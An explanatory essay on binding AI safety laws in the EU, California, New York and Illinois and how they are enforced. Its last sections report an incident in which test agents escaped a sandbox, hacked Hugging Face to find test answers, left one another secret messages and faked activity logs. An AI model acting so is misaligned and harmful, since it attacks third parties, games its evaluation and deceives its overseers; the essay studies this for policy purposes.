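# Making AI regulation effective, and whether regulation alone can keep societies safe

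## What AI safety rules require, and how they are meant to reduce risk

AI safety regulation consists of binding rules that governments set to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California enacted a narrower law in September 2025, as did New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. In June 2026, the US federal government instead issued an executive order that asks developers to cooperate voluntarily. The four laws require developers to assess the risks of their models, document how they manage those risks and report serious incidents. None of the laws requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

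### Frontier models and the risks the laws name

The laws concern foundation models, which learn from a broad body of data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Chatbots and coding agents run on these models. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model". *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples.

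A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers use the amount of computing that goes into training as a proxy. In California, New York and Illinois, the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, each a single arithmetic step such as adding two numbers. The count includes any later training that the developer adds to an existing model. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, the threshold is ten times lower. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it among the models "with systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models as having systemic risk.

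The three states also classify developers by revenue. A company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must meet the heavier duties.

California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), names hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as dangers. The first two mainly involve misuse, where a person gets a model to break into computer networks or to supply the expert help they would otherwise need to make a pathogen. Loss of control means that a model evades the control of its developer or user. The statute defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. New York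 and Illinois use the same figures. The EU covers a wider range of risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and loss of control, as well as harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

### What each law requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU has some paperwork to do. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, it must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The safety duties apply only to models with systemic risk, and they fit on one page. The European Union's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, which is Article 55 of the Act, requires a provider to:

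- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intrusion.

Article 55 does not specify what counts as adequate testing or security, so a provider can rely on a Code of Practice to show that it complies. The Code is voluntary, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* notes, but the duties behind it are mandatory. A provider that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard has to satisfy the Commission by some other adequate means. Article 2, in the amended text set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026), covers anyone who places a general-purpose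 model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

California enacted SB 53 after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53's central requirement is that large frontier developers publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer treats a capability as dangerous, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) from theft. The statute lets each developer set its own thresholds.

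The large developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its own models inside the company. Developers of any size must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page of the governor's emergency services office, links to the portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries.

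New York and Illinois built on what the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template", but New York's law differs in several ways. Its amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services to run the law, and lets that office write rules and consider further reporting requirements. It also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement identifying the company, its owners and its contact persons. This requirement registers the developer and involves no judgment of the model. The wording of the framework duty is also a little tighter. A developer in New York must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each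 subject, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them.

Illinois is the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and disclosure duties, but is not required to certify that the model is safe.

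| Measure | Who is covered | Main safety duties | Who enforces | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers placing models with systemic risk on the EU market (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate risks; report serious incidents; secure the model. The Code of Practice is one way to show compliance | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties: 2 August 2025. Enforcement: 2 August 2026 |
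| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10²⁶ operations); heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; issue transparency reports; report incidents within 15 days; send summaries on internal deployment | Attorney General; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | Attorney General; new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
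| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; yearly disclosure statement; yearly independent audit | Attorney General; reports also go to the state's emergency management agency | Disclosure statement: 1 January 2027. Framework and audit: 1 January 2028 |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Developers of models that the government designates for advanced cyber capabilities | None; a developer may offer up to 30 days' early access | No one, since taking part is voluntary | Agencies had 60 days to set up the process |

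Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to mitigate systemic risks, and the Commission can disagree with the provider about whether it has done so. The American state laws instead require a developer to say what it will do and then do it. A developer can therefore comply with SB 53 by setting itself a modest standard and meeting it, provided its framework covers the ten subjects and its statements are not misleading. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that lawmakers are wise to start with mandatory disclosure, because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules of conduct to keep up.

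### The federal order of June 2026

The provisions on frontier models in President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 are not regulation, because they bind no developer, though the order is often mentioned alongside these laws. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the planned process. Agencies develop classified tests of AI models' abilities in cyberattack and defence, and the director of the National Security Agency uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release. After that, the order envisages a limited release to "trusted partners" chosen with the government. The order expressly rules out reading it as authority for a mandatory licence or permit.

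A company that declines faces no penalty, though Levi and colleagues expect that it could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to federal security resources. They also report that commentators are split. Some welcome the measured approach, some fear it could lead to stricter rules, and others think a voluntary scheme is too weak for the threat. Unlike the state laws, the order provides for direct government testing of a model before its public release. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify on that ground.

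Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release by agreement with the developers. Levi and colleagues consider its role more institutionalised than the American one.

### From a legal text to lower risk

A statute can prevent a cyberattack only by changing what people do, and this takes several steps. The rule has to cover the right actor and the right event. The regulator has to learn the facts and be able to judge them. Breaking the rule has to be worse for the company than obeying it. The company then has to change its conduct, and that change has to reduce the harm.

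Suppose a legislature wants to protect hospitals from AI-driven cyberattacks. It requires developers to test whether a model can break into networks on its own, to put safeguards on any model that can, and to report the results. Calder, a hypothetical company, has a model that can break into networks on its own.

A law that applies only from the day of public release leaves a gap in coverage. Calder uses the model internally for six months before release, and thieves copy its weights in the fourth month, when the law does not yet impose any duty on Calder.

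Suppose the legislature closes this gap. One of Calder's testers then finds that simply rewording a forbidden request gets it past the safeguard, and a manager leaves the finding out of the report. The regulator reads a summary that shows no problem, so it has no reason to ask for more.

Or the report is honest and complete, and shows that the safeguard blocked 97% of harmful requests in Calder's own test. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who tries a hundred times still has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. A regulator without technical staff may well think 97% is high enough and file the report without following up.

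A better-equipped regulator sees the problem and proves a violation. But the largest possible fine is $1 million, and delaying the product to rebuild the safeguard would cost Calder $50 million, so Calder pays the fine.

So the legislature raises the fine. Calder responds by hiring a compliance department, rewriting its framework and holding a review meeting before each release, but doesn't change the safeguard. This is symbolic compliance, in which a company produces the documents and procedures the rule requires without addressing the source of the risk.

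In the last version, Calder rebuilds the safeguard, and it works. The attackers then switch to another developer's open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, and the hospitals suffer as many attacks as before.

Any one of these failures is enough to leave the hospitals no safer, even if every other step works, so small weaknesses add up quickly. If six steps each had an independent 90% chance of working, all six would work only about 53% of the time. At 80% each, they would all work about 26% of the time. Real steps are not independent, because a regulator with good engineers will both ask for better facts and judge them better. These figures therefore illustrate the problem rather than estimate any actual law's chances.

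Existing laws focus mostly on getting information to the regulator. California's legislature said it intended "to create more transparency" and added that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. The EU has given its regulator more ways to assess the information it receives. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself, request information and measures from their providers, and impose sanctions, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office. Legislatures have the least influence over the last step, whether safer conduct at the covered companies reduces harm, because that depends partly on people and models the law doesn't cover.

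### Four meanings of "working"

People who say that an AI law works, or does not, may mean that it is in force, enforceable, complied with or effective. The AI Act shows how far apart the first two can be. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, as EEAS's *Safer and more transparent AI*, a page of the EU's diplomatic service, records. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, with special rules for models already on the market, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. For a whole year, then, providers had legal duties that the Commission could not punish them for neglecting. (The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants.)

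New York's law is at an earlier stage, since no one has to comply with it until 1 January 2027. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Authorities can enforce a rule only if they can detect, prove and penalise violations, so having a legal power in force is not enough. EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to put in place the national authorities that enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems other than general-purpose models. In March 2026, Marcelin found that the Commission's list of national contact points had only eight entries for the 27 member states. All three American statutes require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but their penalty clauses for failing to report cover only large frontier developers. A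 start-up that trains a model above the threshold and earns less than $500 million must therefore report incidents, but faces no civil penalty under these statutes if it doesn't.

Developers can comply with a rule without anyone enforcing it. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 required them to, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. A published framework therefore shows that a developer complies with that part of the law, but it is weak evidence that the law changed anything.

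A rule is effective if it lowers the risk it was written for, which can only be judged by comparison with what would have happened without it. Evidence for that comparison will arrive slowly. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records laws, so the public will see only anonymised summaries, published yearly from 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Even then, the numbers will be hard to interpret, because a rise in reported incidents could come from more dangerous models or from more candid developers.

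## Why many researchers put enforceability first

People who want AI laws to reduce risk can work on enforcing the laws that exist, on passing stricter ones, or on gathering more evidence before doing either. The case for starting with enforcement rests on five premises:

- AI could cause severe harm within a few years.
- Companies give up voluntary commitments when keeping them would mean falling behind competitors.
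- Binding laws now exist, and the practices that regulators and companies settle into during the first years will be hard to change.
- A rule reduces risk only as far as its weakest step allows.
- Legislators will need what regulators learn now in order to write good stricter rules later.

### Who makes the case

The fullest recent work on putting these laws into practice is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. It aims to guide officials implementing SB 53 and similar laws, and its 13 writers came from Carnegie, Oxford, Berkeley and several AI policy and research groups. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, describes research into what powers regulators already have to gather information, monitor compliance and enforce the law,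 and what further powers they need. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) have developed frameworks for third-party compliance reviews, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Engineers contribute through technical AI governance, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) defines as technical analysis and tools that support effective governance.

These works show an active research programme at a handful of institutes whose staff overlap. None of them surveys the field, so they can't show that most governance researchers put enforcement first. Researchers can also work on enforcement without ranking it above everything else. Of the 20 most recent publications LawAI listed in November 2026, four have titles that refer to the EU AI Act or California's law. Others deal with liability, a deal with China and the nationalisation of AI. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*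 (2025), Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman of GovAI call for a new British regulator of the most advanced AI development, which would require new legislation. Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that SB 53 should not be the "final chapter" in American AI governance.

Some people who worked on the Carnegie report have since joined organisations they wrote about. One writer joined the California office that receives SB 53 reports, another joined Anthropic, and an adviser joined OpenAI.

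### How soon severe harm could come

The evidence is strongest for hacking. Ziosi and colleagues point out that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases, and that both risks were hypothetical not long before. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

The evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but this does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

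None of this shows that a catastrophe on the scale the statutes describe is likely. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, acknowledge that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm. Early enforcement can still be justified if there is a real chance that severe harm will arrive before a regulator could be ready. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years. A government that waits until the danger is obvious would probably finish too late.

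### What happened to voluntary commitments

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights and report on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded the companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. It broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

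The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have kept its promise without saying so. Companies also have good reason to publish little about security. Some high marks are uninformative too, since companies that made no audio or image models got full credit for watermarking. A single round of grading also cannot show whether commitments weakened over time, or whether companies under binding rules would have done better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The companies closest to the frontier therefore already scored best, at least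 on paper, so a disclosure law has less to improve than the overall average suggests.

Anthropic's experience is better evidence of what competition does. In 2023 it became the first company to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy implied that Anthropic would pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models became too dangerous. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, saying that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. On the last point, a report by the research organisation RAND had found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions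 to avoid slowing development* quotes a blunter executive, who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund of GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, agree that Anthropic faced a collective action problem. A developer that pauses alone falls behind, while the others go on creating the risk. But they also point out that the commitment to pause was always conditional. A footnote in the earlier policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. That policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy keeps the existing safeguards and adds regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models. Williams and Freund came to see the change as more honest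 than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes outsiders who now regard developers' safety commitments as worthless.

Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise, the pause, before it had to carry it out, and kept promises that were easier to meet. One company's decision does not prove a general rule, but the same reasoning would apply to any developer in a close race. A law can remove the disadvantage of acting alone by binding every competitor, but only if it requires the demanding safeguard itself. SB 53 does not, because it lets each developer write and revise its own framework. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so the pause remained a voluntary commitment even after SB 53 took effect.

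### SB 1047 and the price of waiting

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which did not become law, was stricter than SB 53, which came a year later. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the definition of a covered model.

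If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the bill would have let the state seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing, so the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been above $10 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill also took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Newsom wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

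The veto illustrates what Ziosi and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which legislators may entrench ineffective policies if they act early but may leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. To ease this dilemma, the expert group that Newsom then convened (Bommasani and colleagues) recommended "evidence-generating policy", under which the state requires companies to disclose how they manage risk and enables others to verify the disclosures. SB 53 followed in September 2025. It left out SB 1047's mandatory shutdown capability, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *California's SB 53*, and it did not require audits.

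SB 1047's supporters now say the veto was a mistake. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by "about two years". The dates support this estimate, at least for audits. SB 1047 would have required audits from January 2026, while the first audits under Illinois's law are due in 2028, and California still requires none.

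Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, also believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, which California officials said fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The bill's text partly supports this. Developers would have had to report a model that acted without a user's request if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. They would also have had to secure the model and be able to shut it down, starting before training. But OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test, and the bill's ban on unreasonably risky models exempted training and "reasonable evaluation". SB 1047 might well have produced an earlier official report, but it is much less certain that it would have prevented the attack.

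Opponents of SB 1047 have not conceded. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. Two members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna argued that the federal government should do the regulating. The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, so for now relying on federal regulation leaves a gap.

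A better argument for the veto is that the bill would have locked a poor definition into law. In January 2025, four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. Winter and Bullock note that the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million, far below SB 1047's threshold of $100 million. A state agency could have revised the bill's computing threshold every year, but the dollar threshold would have changed only with inflation unless the legislature passed a new bill.

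### Early rules can entrench mistakes

SB 1047's threshold would have aged badly, as a 1992 US law on home audio taping did. Winter and Bullock note that personal computers made that law mostly obsolete almost at once, and they warn that regulatory regimes are "stickier" than people expect. AEI's *The Value of Waiting* uses finance theory to argue for delay. A regulator that waits to use its authority keeps the option to act when it knows more, and the value of that option counts against any rule passed today.

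Winter and Bullock also want to keep options open, but they think waiting itself closes some of them off. A government can't use its authority well without staff who understand the technology and a lawful way to get information. They therefore favour building up regulators and reporting now, and holding off on detailed rules of conduct.

This answers the objection only in part, because enforcement also has lasting effects. The first regulators have to decide which companies a law covers, how detailed a safety framework must be and which incident reports deserve attention. Ziosi and colleagues expect such choices to shape how California manages risk "for years to come". If the choices are poor, vigorous enforcement will entrench them faster. That is a reason to make early choices carefully and keep them easy to revise. The states differ in how they can make revisions, since California's Department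 of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, whereas New York's new office can write rules itself.

### Whether enforcement is the weakest step

When a rule depends on a series of steps, effort is best directed at the step most likely to fail, and there are signs that this step is enforcement. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Regulators also have little money compared with the companies they oversee. LawAI cites reports that Meta offered a single AI researcher €190 million. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute each have a smaller annual budget, and the American centre's is about $10 million.

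Yet if California's officials read SB 53's threshold correctly, the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and a larger staff would not have changed that. Advocates of stricter rules see a different weakness in what SB 53 requires of companies. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared it with the version of New York's RAISE Act that was then awaiting the governor's signature. The paper praised that version for requiring companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. SB 53 does not contain those duties, so even perfect enforcement would not impose them.

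If a law is only as effective as its weakest step, that is a reason to fix whichever part is failing, which will sometimes mean amending the text. Many people who work on enforcement accept this. LawAI, for example, published recommended amendments to California's incident-reporting provisions in October 2026.

### Who can afford to comply

Stronger enforcement costs companies money, which large companies can more easily afford. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems. Kimura warned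 that the extra staff, technology and review committees could create a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals, but said the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI itself told Newsom in 2025 that early-stage teams often cannot absorb compliance costs.

The American state laws reduce this problem by reserving their heavier duties for high-revenue developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends a similar approach, in which a law might apply to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. The objection is stronger in the EU, where the duties for models with systemic risk apply regardless of the provider's revenue. It would also become stronger in the United States if legislators extended the heavier duties to smaller developers.

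### Learning from weak laws

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI regulation should, at least for now, mainly aim to reduce uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. Gathering the information need not take much work. The Biden administration proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, and so lost a chance to practise handling such reports before it urgently needed them.

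Some advocates of stricter rules worry that work on weak laws will take effort and political attention away from stronger ones. Winter and Bullock reply that anyone who wants more ambitious rules should support the modest measures too, because these can pass now and do not stop anyone from campaigning for more. Campaigners can do both, but legislators have limited time, and a weak law can give them a reason to consider the matter settled. When Mission Local asked about the SB 1047 veto after the Hugging Face attack, Newsom's office pointed to SB 53.

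Other events since SB 53 passed suggest that a weak law can lead to a stronger one. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and SB 53, then asked for a tougher version of SB 53 within a year of its signing. Its security failure probably did more to change its position than any experience of complying with the law. Illinois largely followed California but added the yearly independent audit that California had dropped.

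## Deciding which developers and events a rule covers

A rule applies only to the companies and events that its definitions cover, so before a regulator can enforce it, lawmakers have to decide which developers must comply and what they must report. Even good definitions can go out of date quickly, because developers keep changing how they build models and where they use them.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which companies and models the law covers. Under the statute, which AGORA reproduces, the department must consider whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will apply, how complex that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favour quantities that are easy to count, which may be only loosely related to danger.

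### Training compute

A developer can calculate a model's training compute (the operations used to train it) in advance. For example, 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would together reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about three days and the American threshold of 10²⁶ in about 29 days. SB 53 applies from the start of a run meant to reach the American threshold, because its definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use that much compute. The expert group Newsom convened thought compute might be the "most attractive option" for lawmakers, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

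But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. LawAI expects models trained below 10²⁶ operations to outperform today's best models in the near future. Meanwhile, cheaper chips are bringing more unremarkable models above 10²⁵. Over time, a fixed threshold can therefore miss some dangerous models and cover some harmless ones.

The American count also leaves out the computing done when a model is used. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer, tries several answers or works as a team of agents. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Adding 4 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the state laws apply. If the developer instead runs the model for a hundred times longer on each task, the total stays at 7 × 10²⁵ and the laws do not apply,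 even if the model becomes just as capable.

SB 53 is also unclear about companies that build on someone else's model. The law counts the computing used for both a model's original training and later additions. But it defines a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used", which suggests that a company adding a little training to a large open-weight model may fall outside the law.

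### Revenue

California, New York and Illinois use revenue to decide which frontier developers have the heavier duties. Revenue is easy to verify from a company's accounts, and a revenue threshold spares small companies costs they might struggle to afford. California's legislature raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million before passing SB 53, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

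Revenue is a poor guide to danger, though. A well-funded start-up or a laboratory with a rich owner can train a frontier model before it sells much. Because the states look at revenue from the previous calendar year, a company whose sales rise sharply in February keeps its lighter duties until the following January. The states also count affiliates' revenue, so a small AI team owned by a large retailer would get the heavier duties as soon as it trained a frontier model. Newsom's expert group cautioned against thresholds based on developer characteristics such as headcount, because they can miss important companies.

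A revenue threshold does not depend on how models use computing, but more companies will pass $500 million as the AI market grows, whether or not their models become more dangerous.

### Measured capability

A rule could instead apply to any model that does well enough on tests of dangerous abilities. The federal order of June 2026 works this way for hacking, though only to decide which developers the government invites to cooperate. This kind of rule, called a capability threshold, can cover a small model that is unusually good at something harmful. It is also the best way to account for the computing a model uses when it runs, provided that testers let the model use as much as a real attacker could afford. A model that fails after ten minutes of reasoning may succeed after ten hours, so the rule has to specify how hard the testers must try.

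But nobody can run the tests until the model exists, and by then thieves may have stolen it or the company may have started using it. Testing can also be dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of hacking ability, so duties that started only after a model had passed such a test would have come too late.

### The company rather than the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies that spend heavily on AI research, which avoids having to classify models one by one. LawAI recommends a partial version of this for incident reports. A company that counted as a frontier developer would report incidents involving any of its foundation models, whether released, used internally or still in training. California's whistleblower provisions, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, already refer to deceptive behaviour by any "foundation model", although the state's duty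 to report incidents covers only frontier models.

A company-based rule continues to apply even when the company changes how it builds and runs its models. But it still needs a threshold, such as compute or spending, and it misses everyone below that threshold. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models powered a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and adapted its strategy as it spread. The paper also notes that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. A law on frontier developers does not require most of the people behind those tools to report anything.

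Lawmakers can combine these measures. They can use compute or research spending to identify the main companies early, then extend the duties to everything those companies build. A regulator could add any other model that proves dangerous in tests, as the European Commission can by designating a model as having systemic risk.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a public platform for sharing open-weight models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

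*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, gives the timeline. OpenAI's models first tried to escape the test environment around 9 July. They gained access to the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. No one had told them to. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July, and announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack.

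The attack involved at least two OpenAI models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company released to the public on 9 July, and a more capable model that it had not released. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents running on these models were involved.

### Whether California's law covered it

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four kinds of event. New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

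| Kind of incident | What must have happened | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with model weights | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, results in death or bodily injury | No known death or injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | An autonomous cyberattack, which is a listed cause, but with far less harm |
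| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no known death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Only the deception category can apply without anyone being hurt or suffering a huge loss. The first of its several conditions is that a frontier model was involved. LawAI notes that public information does not confirm whether the unreleased model, which was mainly responsible, was above the compute threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the answer may not have mattered here. But if a model below the threshold had acted alone, SB 53 would not have required a report, even if someone had died.

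The model must also have used deception to get around OpenAI's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible but uncertain, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, outside investigators reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to show.

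The deception must also have happened "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* took this to exclude OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking in a closed environment and did not plan for its models to deceive it or attack a real company.

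The hardest condition to meet is that the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think that an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute. One could reply that SB 53 lists both autonomous cyberattacks and evading a developer's control as ways a catastrophe could happen, and that these models did both. The statute does not say how much extra risk is material, so a developer that prefers not to report can defend that choice.

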